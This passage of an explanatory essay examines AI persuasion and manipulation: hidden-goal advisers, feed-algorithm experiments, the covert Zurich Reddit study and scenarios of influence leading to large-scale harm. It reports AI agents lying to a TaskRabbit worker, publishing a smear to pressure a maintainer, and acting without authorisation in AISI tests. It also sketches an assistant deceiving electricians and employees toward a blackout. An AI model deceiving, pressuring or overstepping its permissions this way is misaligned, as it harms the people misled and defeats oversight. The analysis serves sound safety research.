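| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8 percent for financial decisions with the helpful adviser, which would still leave a wide gap.)

Giving the adviser the list of tactics did not increase the harm, but it made the manipulation easier to detect. In the financial problems, 29 percent of people whose adviser had the list remarked on signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13 percent of those whose adviser had only the hidden goal. Most people still found both advisers helpful. In the emotional problems, fewer than one in ten people noticed any such signs.

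Sabour and colleagues slightly overstate their findings when they conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm without expert knowledge of manipulation. Even the adviser without the list was told to influence people covertly and to think about each person's beliefs, emotions and weaknesses, and it had their personality test results. A system given only a score might not look for those weaknesses at all. The shoppers also had no money at stake and were choosing between products without brand names, so many had little reason to keep their first choice.

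Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation is much larger, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on public policy, finance and health. They told one version of the model to pursue a hidden goal using particular manipulative tactics, and another to pursue the hidden goal without deceiving people or making things up. A third group of participants read information cards instead of talking to the model. The cards were also one-sided, so that any extra effect of the model would not come just from hearing only one side.

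Unlike Sabour and colleagues, the DeepMind researchers measured how often the model used manipulative tactics, which they call its *propensity*, separately from how much it changed people's beliefs and behaviour, which they call its *efficacy*. To measure behaviour, they asked people to make commitments after the conversation, including one involving money. The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but the conversations with the most manipulative tactics weren't consistently the most effective. The results also varied by topic and country, so a model that does little harm in a British test about policy might do more in an Indian test about health.

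That finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to control manipulation by scanning for it. A filter that removed every guilt trip from an assistant's messages would reduce its propensity, but the assistant might influence people just as much. The efficacy figure also has a limitation, which the researchers acknowledge by calling it *persuasive* efficacy. When a conversation contains both a guilt trip and a good argument, the figure doesn't distinguish which one changed the person's mind.

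### Why people give way

The leading explanation for the AI systems' success is the quantity of information they supply. An AI persuader wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation, at 294 words a reply, while a coached debater wrote fewer than 300 in total. The AI's text contained about 37 checkable claims. When the researchers slowed the AI down, that number fell to about 12, and participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell much further than their ratings of how understood they felt.

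Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. The relationship is logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 helps about as much as going from 20 to 40. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study led by Hackenburg, found a similar pattern. It covered 19 models and more than 700 political issues, and the researchers counted and checked 466,769 claims. Simon reports that models that included more facts in their answers were more persuasive, while tailoring answers to a person's views and background, which people have feared since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, had little effect.

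Claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. In the experiments with expert persuaders, counting all of a persuader's claims predicted persuasion better than counting only the accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether the participant thought the persuader had made things up. If persuasion means offering reasons that someone can examine and reject, a machine that makes 37 claims in a quarter of an hour meets the definition only nominally, because nobody checks that many claims during a chat.

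However, the number of claims is probably only part of the explanation. Coaching raised the debaters' average by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 percent, which implies a new average of roughly four and a half. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many claims and was no more persuasive. Either the debaters' claims were better, or something else about talking to them helped. The number of claims also explains actions poorly, since the most informative conversations produced the fewest signatures.

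Another explanation is that people don't bother to argue with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments by Tomaino and Jung in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. All of them talked to a language model, but some believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. People said that an AI has no real opinions, or has fixed ones, so there is no point in trying to persuade it. If people don't bother to type an objection, they may not think it through either.

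Hackenburg and colleagues never told participants whether their partner was an AI, so knowing they were talking to an AI could have made people easier to persuade only if they guessed. Many probably did, because the AI could produce 294 words in a second, far faster than a person can type. Participants rated the slowed-down AI as noticeably more human. Slowing it down therefore both reduced the number of facts it gave and made it harder to recognize as an AI. We can't tell from its tie with the debaters which change mattered more.

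Requiring an AI to disclose that it is an AI may not protect people from its influence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. If Tomaino is right, telling people they are talking to a machine could even make them easier to persuade, at least on questions they care little about. Most people care more about their heating than about when to exercise, and might be more willing to argue about it.

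### Where the persuasion has gone

Tadepalli has looked for the effects of AI persuasion and found very little. If AI systems can beat champion debaters and anyone can rent one, those effects should be visible by now.

His main evidence is the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90 percent of that and lost badly, and in key races Democrats did about four points better than polls had predicted. A few campaigns also used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. One reported that only 1.7 percent of the voters it contacted replied, and that 10 to 20 percent of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is 17 to 34 long conversations for every 10,000 voters contacted.

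Foreign propaganda seems even less effective. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used ChatGPT, from 2024, covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The evidence about advertisements is weaker than it looks. An advertisement is a one-way message, even if an AI wrote it, and the experiments found the largest effects in conversations. Elections also depend on the economy, the candidates and many other things, so a party can lose even if its advertisements are persuasive. The text-message figures are much better evidence. Even if every voter who replied had moved as far as people did in the experiments, about 13 points on a 100-point scale, the average for all the voters contacted would have risen by only 0.2 points.

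Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments test persuasion in "easy mode". Participants have agreed to take part, are paid to read long messages, and may not care much about the subject. A canvasser, by contrast, first has to get people to keep the door open. Simon also thinks getting attention is the hard part. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 for each voter whose mind it changes, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Generating the messages costs almost nothing, but the total is only about a quarter to a half lower, presumably because campaigns still have to pay to reach people.

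Linch considers a wider set of skills, including getting attention, building relationships and deceiving people, and judges with moderate uncertainty that current AI is somewhere between an average person and an average professional at them. Linch draws on several kinds of evidence and gives the apparent lack of effects in the world more weight than the experiments.

One reply is that experiments may understate what the models can do because researchers haven't found the best way to use them. GPT-4o's written arguments scored at about the 78th percentile of human ones in a test by OpenAI, but at about the 98th in a covert experiment on a Reddit forum, where the model also lied about who it was. Linch counts the gap as some evidence that experiments understate the models' abilities, but OpenAI's contractors rated the quality of the arguments, while the Reddit researchers measured how often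 the model changed people's minds.

The Reddit case also illustrates a second reply, that research ethics limit what experiments can test. Researchers can't let a model threaten participants, invent a dying relative or spend months making a lonely person dependent on it. A system pursuing a bad objective would not be held to these limits. But this reply weakens Tadepalli's argument less than it might seem to, because foreign propagandists aren't held to them either, and they have mostly failed.

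Another possible explanation is that few people have seriously tried to use these tools. Only a handful of campaigns used conversational chatbots in 2026, and OpenAI's first report describes operations that relied on models from 2024 or earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues finished their experiments in May 2026, which left campaigns only a few months to copy them. But slow adoption could account for almost any missing effect, so this explanation will become less convincing if the tools are widely used in another round of elections and still have no visible effect. In a later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI systems could soon exceed the best human persuaders, which would make today's failures a poor guide to what later systems can do.

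The sceptics have the stronger argument about messages from strangers, but it applies less easily to a system that people already open every day, because that system doesn't first have to get them to engage with it. Tadepalli explicitly leaves out an AI that controls a platform and could manipulate its recommendations, because he is interested in direct argument, which is what the experiments measured.

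### Influence that nobody requested

In all these persuasion experiments on real people, researchers chose the goal and told the model to pursue it, and each conversation lasted minutes or, at most, one session. Nobody has tested a system that influences real people unprompted, over months, for an objective of its own. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained discovered harmful tactics without instructions, but their users were simulated.

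An experiment combining the two would reward a system for people's reactions, have them use it for months, and watch whether it learned to harm them. Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in such research isn't defensible. Companies do train chatbots on real users' reactions, as Meta did with heart reactions, but counting those doesn't show whether someone made a worse decision about, for example, their marriage.

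The closest thing to a long-term test is a set of studies on AI companionship that followed people over time. Gausen, a researcher at the AI Security Institute, reported them in a talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (2025). Participants came to want an AI's company more while enjoying it less, a pattern that resembles addiction. They grew most attached to systems that sought a relationship moderately, rather than to those that sought one most strongly. Gausen argued that training on short-term preferences may select for features of this kind. But the researchers had set how much each system sought a relationship, so no system developed that behaviour on its own.

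Outside the persuasion experiments, there is one clear case of AI agents trying to influence people unprompted. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute discovered that agents had acted on the live internet without permission in 19 of 122 cybersecurity tests it had run. Straight Arrow's *What is 'Social Engineering?'* reports that some had created fake profiles and emails to convince real people to let them edit real code. According to the AI Security Institute, one model tried to persuade the maintainer of a piece of open-source software to accept malicious changes. It had been instructed to solve a security challenge, and deceiving the maintainer was a way to do it. These few attempts show that agents can arrive at deception on their own, but without a comparison group they can't show how often people would be deceived.

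## What being part of everyday networks adds

The fourth premise is that being part of everyday networks gives an AI system reach. In the persuasion experiments, a system typically spent about a quarter of an hour with a stranger. The energy assistant is on the phones of ten million households every evening. It has a record of when each family cooks and washes, many families have come to trust it, and one trained policy chooses the messages for all of them. This position has several advantages, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

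### Small changes in many homes

Suppose a new message gets only one household in a hundred to turn off the heating. Someone who tried it on a street of fifty homes would more likely than not see no effect. Across ten million homes, it would get about 100,000 households to turn off the heating, affecting more than 200,000 people.

Size also lets a system learn from effects too small for any human persuader to notice. If the assistant sends one message to five million homes and a different message to another five million, one evening's readings are enough to distinguish a message that works on 10 percent of homes from one that works on 10.1 percent. A canvasser who talks to twenty people a day would need centuries to detect the same difference.

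A national newspaper also reaches millions of people, but its readers hear from advertisers, politicians and relatives as well, who often push in different directions. Suppose 10,000 independent advisers look after 1,000 homes each, and each adviser can get ten of those homes to change their heating. If they all recommend less heating, 100,000 homes turn it down. If each adviser tosses a coin to choose between recommending more heating and less, most of the changes cancel out, and the net shift is typically about 1,000 homes. In general, N pushes of size d add up to

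N × d if they all go the same way, but typically only about √N × d if each goes a random way.

A single assistant with one objective pushes every home the same way. Real persuaders don't choose their direction at random, however, and even a slight lean restores much of the effect. If 55 percent of the advisers recommend less heating, the expected net shift is 10,000 homes. The argument therefore doesn't depend on one system having a monopoly. Several competing feeds that all earn money from clicks could push people in a similar direction without coordinating, though two systems with opposite objectives could largely cancel each other out.

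Repeated contact might matter because persuasion wears off. Most of the effect in the contest with expert debaters had disappeared ten months later. An assistant that writes every evening can renew an effect before it fades. Suppose a message moves opinion by one point and half of any effect disappears each month. Repeating the message monthly brings the total close to two points (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), where it stays as long as the messages continue. On these assumptions, repetition makes a small effect last but doesn't make it large. Families may also start ignoring a warning they have read thirty times.

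### What a feed shows people

Someone who argues with a chatbot can draw on what they have read elsewhere, but a feed determines part of that reading. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking, which favoured posts likely to get a reaction, with a feed that put the newest posts first. The ranking amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to people outside the author's group.

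In a later Stanford study, described in Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), researchers asked 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about their personal values and scored the posts in their feeds on the same 19-value scale. The algorithm was more likely to put a post in someone's "For You" feed if the post clashed with that person's values.

404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) explains the likely reason. Replies made up only 6.8 percent of users' interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn a great deal from them, and people often reply to posts that annoy them. The data came from September and October 2024. After the study appeared, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, confirmed that the feed had favoured replies and said that it no longer did. He said that giving much more weight to replies to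 friends' posts had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude.

X's feed is a good example of a misspecified objective in a deployed system, because it counted an angry reply as a sign of interest. But the Stanford study was observational and measured what people saw, not whether it changed them. People's values still clashed with the posts the feed kept showing them, which gives little reason to think the feed had changed their values to match the posts, although nobody had measured those values before they joined X.

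### Switching the algorithm off and on

To find out whether feeds change people, researchers have to assign feeds at random. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with Meta during the 2020 US election that gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they saw less abuse. Their political knowledge and attitudes, including their hostility to the other party, did not change significantly. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three more Meta trials that found no effect on political attitudes. One minimised reshared posts, another showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, and the third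 removed political advertisements.

In the largest trial, reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2024) worked with a TikTok-like platform in India that had nearly 200 million users. The platform replaced the personalised feeds of one million randomly chosen users with random posts, while a comparison group of four million kept the usual feed. In the first month, people with random feeds saw 27 percent fewer "toxic" posts, meaning political posts that attacked India's Muslim minority, and spent 35 percent less time on the platform. But they shared the toxic posts they did see at an 18 percent higher rate, mainly because users who already liked such posts went looking for them.

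A later survey of about 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the groups, and was precise enough to rule out even a one-point rise on an index of progressive views. Kalra estimates that cutting people's exposure to toxic posts by 1 percent reduces how much they share such posts by only 0.16 percent. This suggests that existing tastes explain most of what people share, at least in the short run.

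These results seem to show that feeds don't change political attitudes, but most of the trials removed or weakened an algorithm that people had already used for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested both directions. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. The table gives the effect of switching, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed:

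| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Switching the algorithm off had no effect distinguishable from chance. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news outlets, and people who switched it on began following conservative activists. Users kept following such accounts after the algorithm was off, which helps to explain why switching it off had so little effect.

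Across all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, about the distance from the 50th percentile of opinion to the 55th. This result comes from only about 1,200 people, who may not be typical because they had been using the chronological feed even though it wasn't the default. Switching the algorithm on or off didn't change people's party loyalty or their hostility to the other party. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identity.

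Changing which political posts people see can change how they feel about the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts on X that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. A browser extension then moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others. The experiment had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with feeds left unchanged for the first three. People who saw fewer of the posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder.

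Stray and colleagues ran a longer experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X, with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. They tried five alternative rankings, which, for example, promoted posts that both parties would value or added news from reliable sources. On average, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees. Well-being, knowledge of the news and support for partisan violence didn't change. The effect after six months was no larger than the effect after a week in the earlier experiment, although the rankings were different and the extension couldn't change what people saw on their phones.

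### What the trials imply about changing preferences

These trials only partly support Russell's argument that a feed can gain clicks by making its users more predictable. They show that a feed can change people's opinions about current issues, their feelings about opponents, and whom they follow. The change in whom they follow matters most for his argument, because it affects which posts they will see and click on later. But the changes were small, and none of the trials showed that users had become more predictable or that X's training had favoured conservative posts because of their later effects on users.

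The engagement figures also make it doubtful that a feed gains much by making people hostile. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent when they altered the number of hostile posts, and hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. In the longer experiment, people spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and 20 seconds more on X. On these figures, scoring a feed on engagement would create little incentive to cultivate or avoid hostility.

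### One policy for everyone

All these trials changed the feeds of only a small fraction of users, which can hide effects that appear when a platform changes its policy for everyone. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that even a chronological feed contains posts that a user's friends found through the algorithm and shared. The algorithm may also have partly shaped the user's list of friends. In Kalra's trial, only one user in 200 got the random feed, so people who made toxic videos had no reason to stop.

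*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) concluded that a chronological feed would consistently make the debate as a whole less segregated. Gauthier and colleagues had found that such a feed had no effect on individual users' hostility. Both results could be right, since people may mix more with the other side without becoming less hostile toward it. Stray and colleagues expect their rankings to have a larger effect if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because people who write posts would adapt to them.

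A policy can even have a different kind of effect when it is applied to everyone than when it is applied to a few people. If the energy company had tested the message about cheap electricity after nine on a thousand families with electric cars, those families would have added seven megawatts to demand at nine o'clock, which would hardly have affected the grid. The company could have run an honest, well-designed test and still caused a blackout by sending the message to everyone.

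### A covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI-controlled accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there post an opinion, ask others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. The experiment is a rare field test of AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were taking part.

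The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how it worked. For each new post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and an account posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three AI versions, and compared the results with those of ordinary human replies:

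| Who replied | Share of replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI that saw only the post | 17% |
| AI that also had guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics | 18% |
| AI trained on earlier replies that had earned deltas | 9% |
| Human users | 3% |

The personal data made almost no difference, but another model had guessed it from people's old posts, and it was crude compared with what an assistant could learn from a year of conversations. Other evidence is mixed. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which a language model changed people's minds more than human debaters did when it had personal information about them, but had less of an advantage without it. Personal data may be more useful for choosing whom to manipulate than for tailoring what to say to them. The therapy chatbots that learned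 to encourage gamblers used the notes about each user to select whom to exploit.

The comparison with human users is the weakest part of the experiment. The researchers randomised posts among the three AI versions but not between AI and people, and they compared the best of 16 AI drafts with unselected human comments. They also dropped posts that users had deleted, which reduced 1,061 posts to 478. If the three versions had about equal numbers of posts and none of the deleted posts would have earned a delta, the AI's overall rate would fall to roughly 7 percent. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a similar figure, with 137 deltas for 1,783 comments. That is still more than twice the human rate. But people award deltas publicly, in a forum for those who want to hear the other side, and nobody checked whether their opinions had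 changed a month later.

It is also unclear how much of the success came from lying. Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that the accounts claimed an identity in 43 percent and appealed to personal experience in 65 percent. Linch thinks the ease with which the models lied is more informative than their exact success rate. But at least some of the models had instructions to disregard ethics, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have lied unprompted.

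The study had serious ethical faults. No one on the forum had consented, and according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible and said they had checked every comment for harm. A university ethics board had approved the project, but according to the University of Melbourne's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, the approval covered arguments based on values, and the researchers soon went beyond these. The lead researcher received a formal warning. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university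 said the results would not be published.

### Trust and dependence

Forum members never publicly questioned whether the Zurich accounts were human, so the accounts benefited from the trust members give each other. People who know a chatbot is a machine need another reason to trust it, and being agreed with seems to give them one. In a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, cited by Jaidka and Ahmed, leading models endorsed users' actions much more often than people did. Users whose actions were endorsed became more certain they were right and less willing to repair a damaged relationship. Jaidka and Ahmed describe a loop in which a chatbot's approval makes it seem more credible, so people rely on it more.

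*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of a therapy chatbot that may keep conversations going by offering emotional validation, even if this delays the patient's progress. If the company charges for use, slow progress earns it more money.

Evidence from people who use chatbots is consistent with this. The AI Security Institute's 2025 companionship studies found addiction-like attachment, and some users in Anthropic's 2026 analysis regretted sending messages that Claude had written.

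Dependence could give a system two advantages over a persuasive stranger. People come back without any effort on the system's part, and they may stop checking its advice against anyone else's. The evidence so far mainly concerns attachment and reliance, and it doesn't show that someone who depends on a chatbot can be led toward a goal they would otherwise reject.

### Rivals, scarce attention and users who adapt

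An embedded system still has to compete for people's time. In Kalra's trial, the users whose feeds changed most were likely to leave the platform, and they reported spending more time on other platforms. The X users Piccardi and colleagues studied saw an average of 158 posts a day, so any one post was a tiny part of what they read. A family can also mute the energy assistant if it sends too many alarming messages.

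Users also change their behaviour once they understand how a system works. Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, give the example of a Facebook user who finds a post interesting but doesn't click, for fear of seeing a hundred more like it. Facebook might respond by measuring how long people look at each post, and users might then start scrolling faster. Using a mathematical model of this interaction, Cen and colleagues show that a platform's predictions about how people would react to a new algorithm can become arbitrarily bad. That would hamper both a system trying to manipulate people and one trying to serve them better.

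Shirali models how much foresight a user needs to steer an algorithm. The model divides each user into a deliberate part, which decides whether to open something, and an impulsive part, which decides how long to stay. Suppose tempting videos keep a woman watching for 30 minutes and calm ones for 10, though she gets more out of the calm ones. A feed scored on viewing time will show her tempting videos unless she refuses more than two in three of them, since a third of 30 minutes is 10.

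She loses something by refusing, because even a tempting video is better than none. In a simplified version, a tempting video is worth one point to her and a calm one two, and the feed switches to calm videos after four refusals in a row. If she accepts everything, she gets one point per video. If she refuses the first four, she gets nothing from them and two points from each video after that. The two totals are equal after eight videos, and refusing gives her more from the ninth. A user who looks at least nine videos ahead will therefore steer the feed by refusing, while one who looks only five ahead will keep accepting.

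Shirali shows that each type of user in the model has such a critical horizon. Users who look further ahead align the algorithm with their interests, while the algorithm aligns the others with its own objective. The critical horizon can be long, partly because the feed has to distinguish this woman from people who really prefer tempting videos. A signal that takes even a little extra effort to send can shorten it a lot. For example, a button that takes an extra click and does nothing else would let her object to a video and still watch it.

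The model assumes that people's interests stay fixed during a session, so the short-sighted users get worse recommendations but don't come to want different things. If the feed had already changed someone's tastes, that person would see no reason to refuse its recommendations. The model also assumes that the feed can adapt to each type of user. If the energy assistant instead learns one policy from the average of ten million homes, a family that turns its heating back on has almost no effect on that policy.

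### Moving a population and moving a person

Changing an average is very different from getting a particular person to do a particular thing. Switching on X's algorithm raised the share of people with a negative view of Zelensky by 7.4 percentage points. This is a large effect for a feed, but it probably didn't change most people's answers, and nobody could have predicted whose answers would change.

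This doesn't matter for the meter reading, since one cold home counts as much as another. But it matters a great deal if the assistant needs one particular landlord to replace a boiler. A message that works on one person in a hundred will probably fail on that landlord, even if it would work on 100,000 other people. Plans that depend on several particular people are harder still. A plan that needs five managers to agree succeeds about 3 percent of the time if the assistant has an independent, even chance of persuading each one.

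Feed experiments are therefore weak evidence of whether an AI system could get a particular official to sign an order or a particular engineer to hand over a password. That depends less on how many people the system reaches than on what it knows about that person, how often they talk and how much the person trusts it. There is much less field evidence on these factors than on feeds. The petition experiments are more relevant because they measured actions, but most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause.

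Some tasks fall between these cases because any one of many people could do them. Suppose 300 employees of the electricity company can each change the assistant's permissions, and a deceptive request works on one person in a hundred. If their responses are independent, the chance that at least one of them agrees is about 95 percent. A weak effect on a population can therefore be enough to get a specific task done. But the assistant would have to ask many people who would refuse, and any of them could report the request.

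## How influence over people could become large-scale harm

The energy assistant harmed a million households by getting each one to turn off a heater. The fifth premise is a bigger claim, that influence over people could be enough to black out a country or overturn a government. A system with no body needs people to do everything it can't do through a network, so whether the premise is true depends on what people will do for the system.

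An AI system's influence over people could lead to large-scale harm in four main ways. It might get people to do physical work by paying, asking or deceiving them. It might sway an official, an engineer or an overseer who is making an important decision. It might steer institutions such as courts and regulators through the documents and messages they act on. Or it might gradually change what people want and believe until the change is hard to undo.

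### Getting people to do physical work

Suppose the electricity company lets its assistant book electricians and gives it a budget for cutting evening use. A frightened family can turn its heating back on the next day, so a more permanent change would score better. An assistant that plans could get one like this:

1. It tells families that their heating is due for a free safety check.
2. It tells electricians that these customers have asked for a timer that cuts power to the heaters between five and nine.
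3. An electrician fits the timer, and the assistant pays £100.
4. The home saves six kilowatt-hours every evening, whatever the family thinks of the assistant's messages.

Hiring electricians to do the work in ten thousand homes would cost a million pounds. They would all be honest people doing what looked like an ordinary job. The plan would work only if the system could spend money and make bookings, the work could be split into tasks that looked harmless, and people believed what the system told them the work was for.

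The number of people involved is also the plan's main weakness. If each visit has a 1 percent chance of prompting somebody to ring the company, the chance that nobody has rung after 300 visits is only about 5 percent. After 10,000 visits, the company should have had about a hundred calls. The plan could then continue only if nobody acted on the calls or if the assistant was answering them.

The assistant might not need to lie. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that really is in their interests and show them why. He compares the persuader to a market maker, a trader who buys shares from people who want to sell now, sells them to others later and keeps a small margin, so that everyone gains. The assistant could offer families £50 off their bill for accepting a timer and explain exactly what the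 timer does. Many would agree and have no reason to complain.

Binder thinks AI systems could become superhumanly good at finding such deals. But they can only find deals that people would accept, and few people would knowingly help cause a blackout for £50. The greater danger is a deal that benefits each person who accepts it but does harm when many people accept it, like the cheap electricity that led a million families to charge their cars at the same minute.

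The best-known evidence for this route is a 2023 test of GPT-4 involving a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle websites use to keep out bots. In Harari's account, GPT-4 couldn't solve the puzzle, so it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* compares this story with transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the test. The testers had told GPT-4 to hire a person and given it a TaskRabbit account, a credit card and the name Mary Brown. They also dealt with the site on its behalf. When GPT-4 lost track of the job, they reminded it that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. OpenAI left all this out of its published account, which Harari's version closely follows.

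GPT-4 made up the excuse about its eyesight, but the test is not evidence that it would have thought of hiring anyone. Quanta Magazine calls the excuse unsurprising, since the internet is full of accounts of the trouble that CAPTCHAs cause people with poor sight. Those accounts may explain where the lie came from, but the lie still worked. The case shows that one person did a small job for a stranger with a plausible excuse. The testers had to supply an account, a card and a goal, but any user can give an agent the same things.

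### Swaying the person who decides

Some decisions rest with one person or a handful of people, such as the engineer who approves new software or the official who signs an order. A system could cause large-scale harm by influencing such a decision if it can reach the right person and nobody else checks the decision. Two incidents from 2026 involved decisions of this kind in open-source software, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, and a maintainer decides which changes to accept.

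Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In February he rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project requires the involvement of a human who understands the code. The agent looked through his past work, searched the internet for personal information and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented made-up details as fact. Shambaugh's first account, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), describes this as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

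The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to The Shamblog's follow-up, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*, the operator had set the agent up as a social experiment, told it to fix bugs in scientific software and asked it to blog about its work. After that, the operator mostly sent it messages of five to ten words, such as instructions to answer comments itself instead of asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was published, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

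The operator shaped the agent's character, or at least allowed it to develop. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole. The agent could edit this file, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had been added.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75 percent that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's instruction or approval, 20 percent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 percent that a person was pretending to be an AI. The code, the attack and a later apology all appeared within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. But the operator's story is impossible to verify, and people do pose as agents. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated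 Quotes About AI Generated Article* points out that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a lot of obviously human activity. (As the headline indicates, press coverage of the affair had its own trouble with AI.)

Even if the agent acted alone, someone had given it a quarrelsome personality, so the case doesn't show that a neutral coding agent would attack a critic. Shambaugh wrote that he could handle a blog post. He worried more about people with something to hide, who might give in to a similar threat.

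In the second incident, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered in July, an agent invented several people to press a maintainer to approve its malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort. AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, so the incident is much better evidence than the GPT-4 test that an agent can turn to deception on its own. But AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters and given the agents open internet access. In some runs it had also worded the task wrongly, which led the agent to believe there was no permitted way to solve it. The wording mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task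 properly.

It is also unclear whether the agent took the maintainer for a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated too. If the model really believed this, the incident is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real, although the effect on the maintainer was the same either way. The reasons it gave were invalid, however, and it often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly.

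Both maintainers were dealing with strangers, whom they had good reason to distrust. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that an AI adviser would be unlike the salesman people usually imagine, because people will rely on it out of self-interest. The danger is that they won't notice when a piece of its advice is flawed. An engineer whose adviser has been right 999 times has good grounds for accepting the thousandth recommendation without spending a day checking it.

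Leaders have always had advisers with their own aims, and they protect themselves by listening to several who disagree. This works as long as leaders can follow the arguments and the advisers don't all share the same fault. AI advisers that run on the same model could all be wrong in the same way.

### Setting institutions in motion

The energy assistant could put pressure on the landlord who won't replace his boiler by sending the old complaint about his fire exits to the fire authority. The authority might have to inspect the building, and the landlord might have to answer in writing and tell his insurer. The complaint may be true, and the officials would be doing their jobs, but the assistant would have chosen whom they investigated and when.

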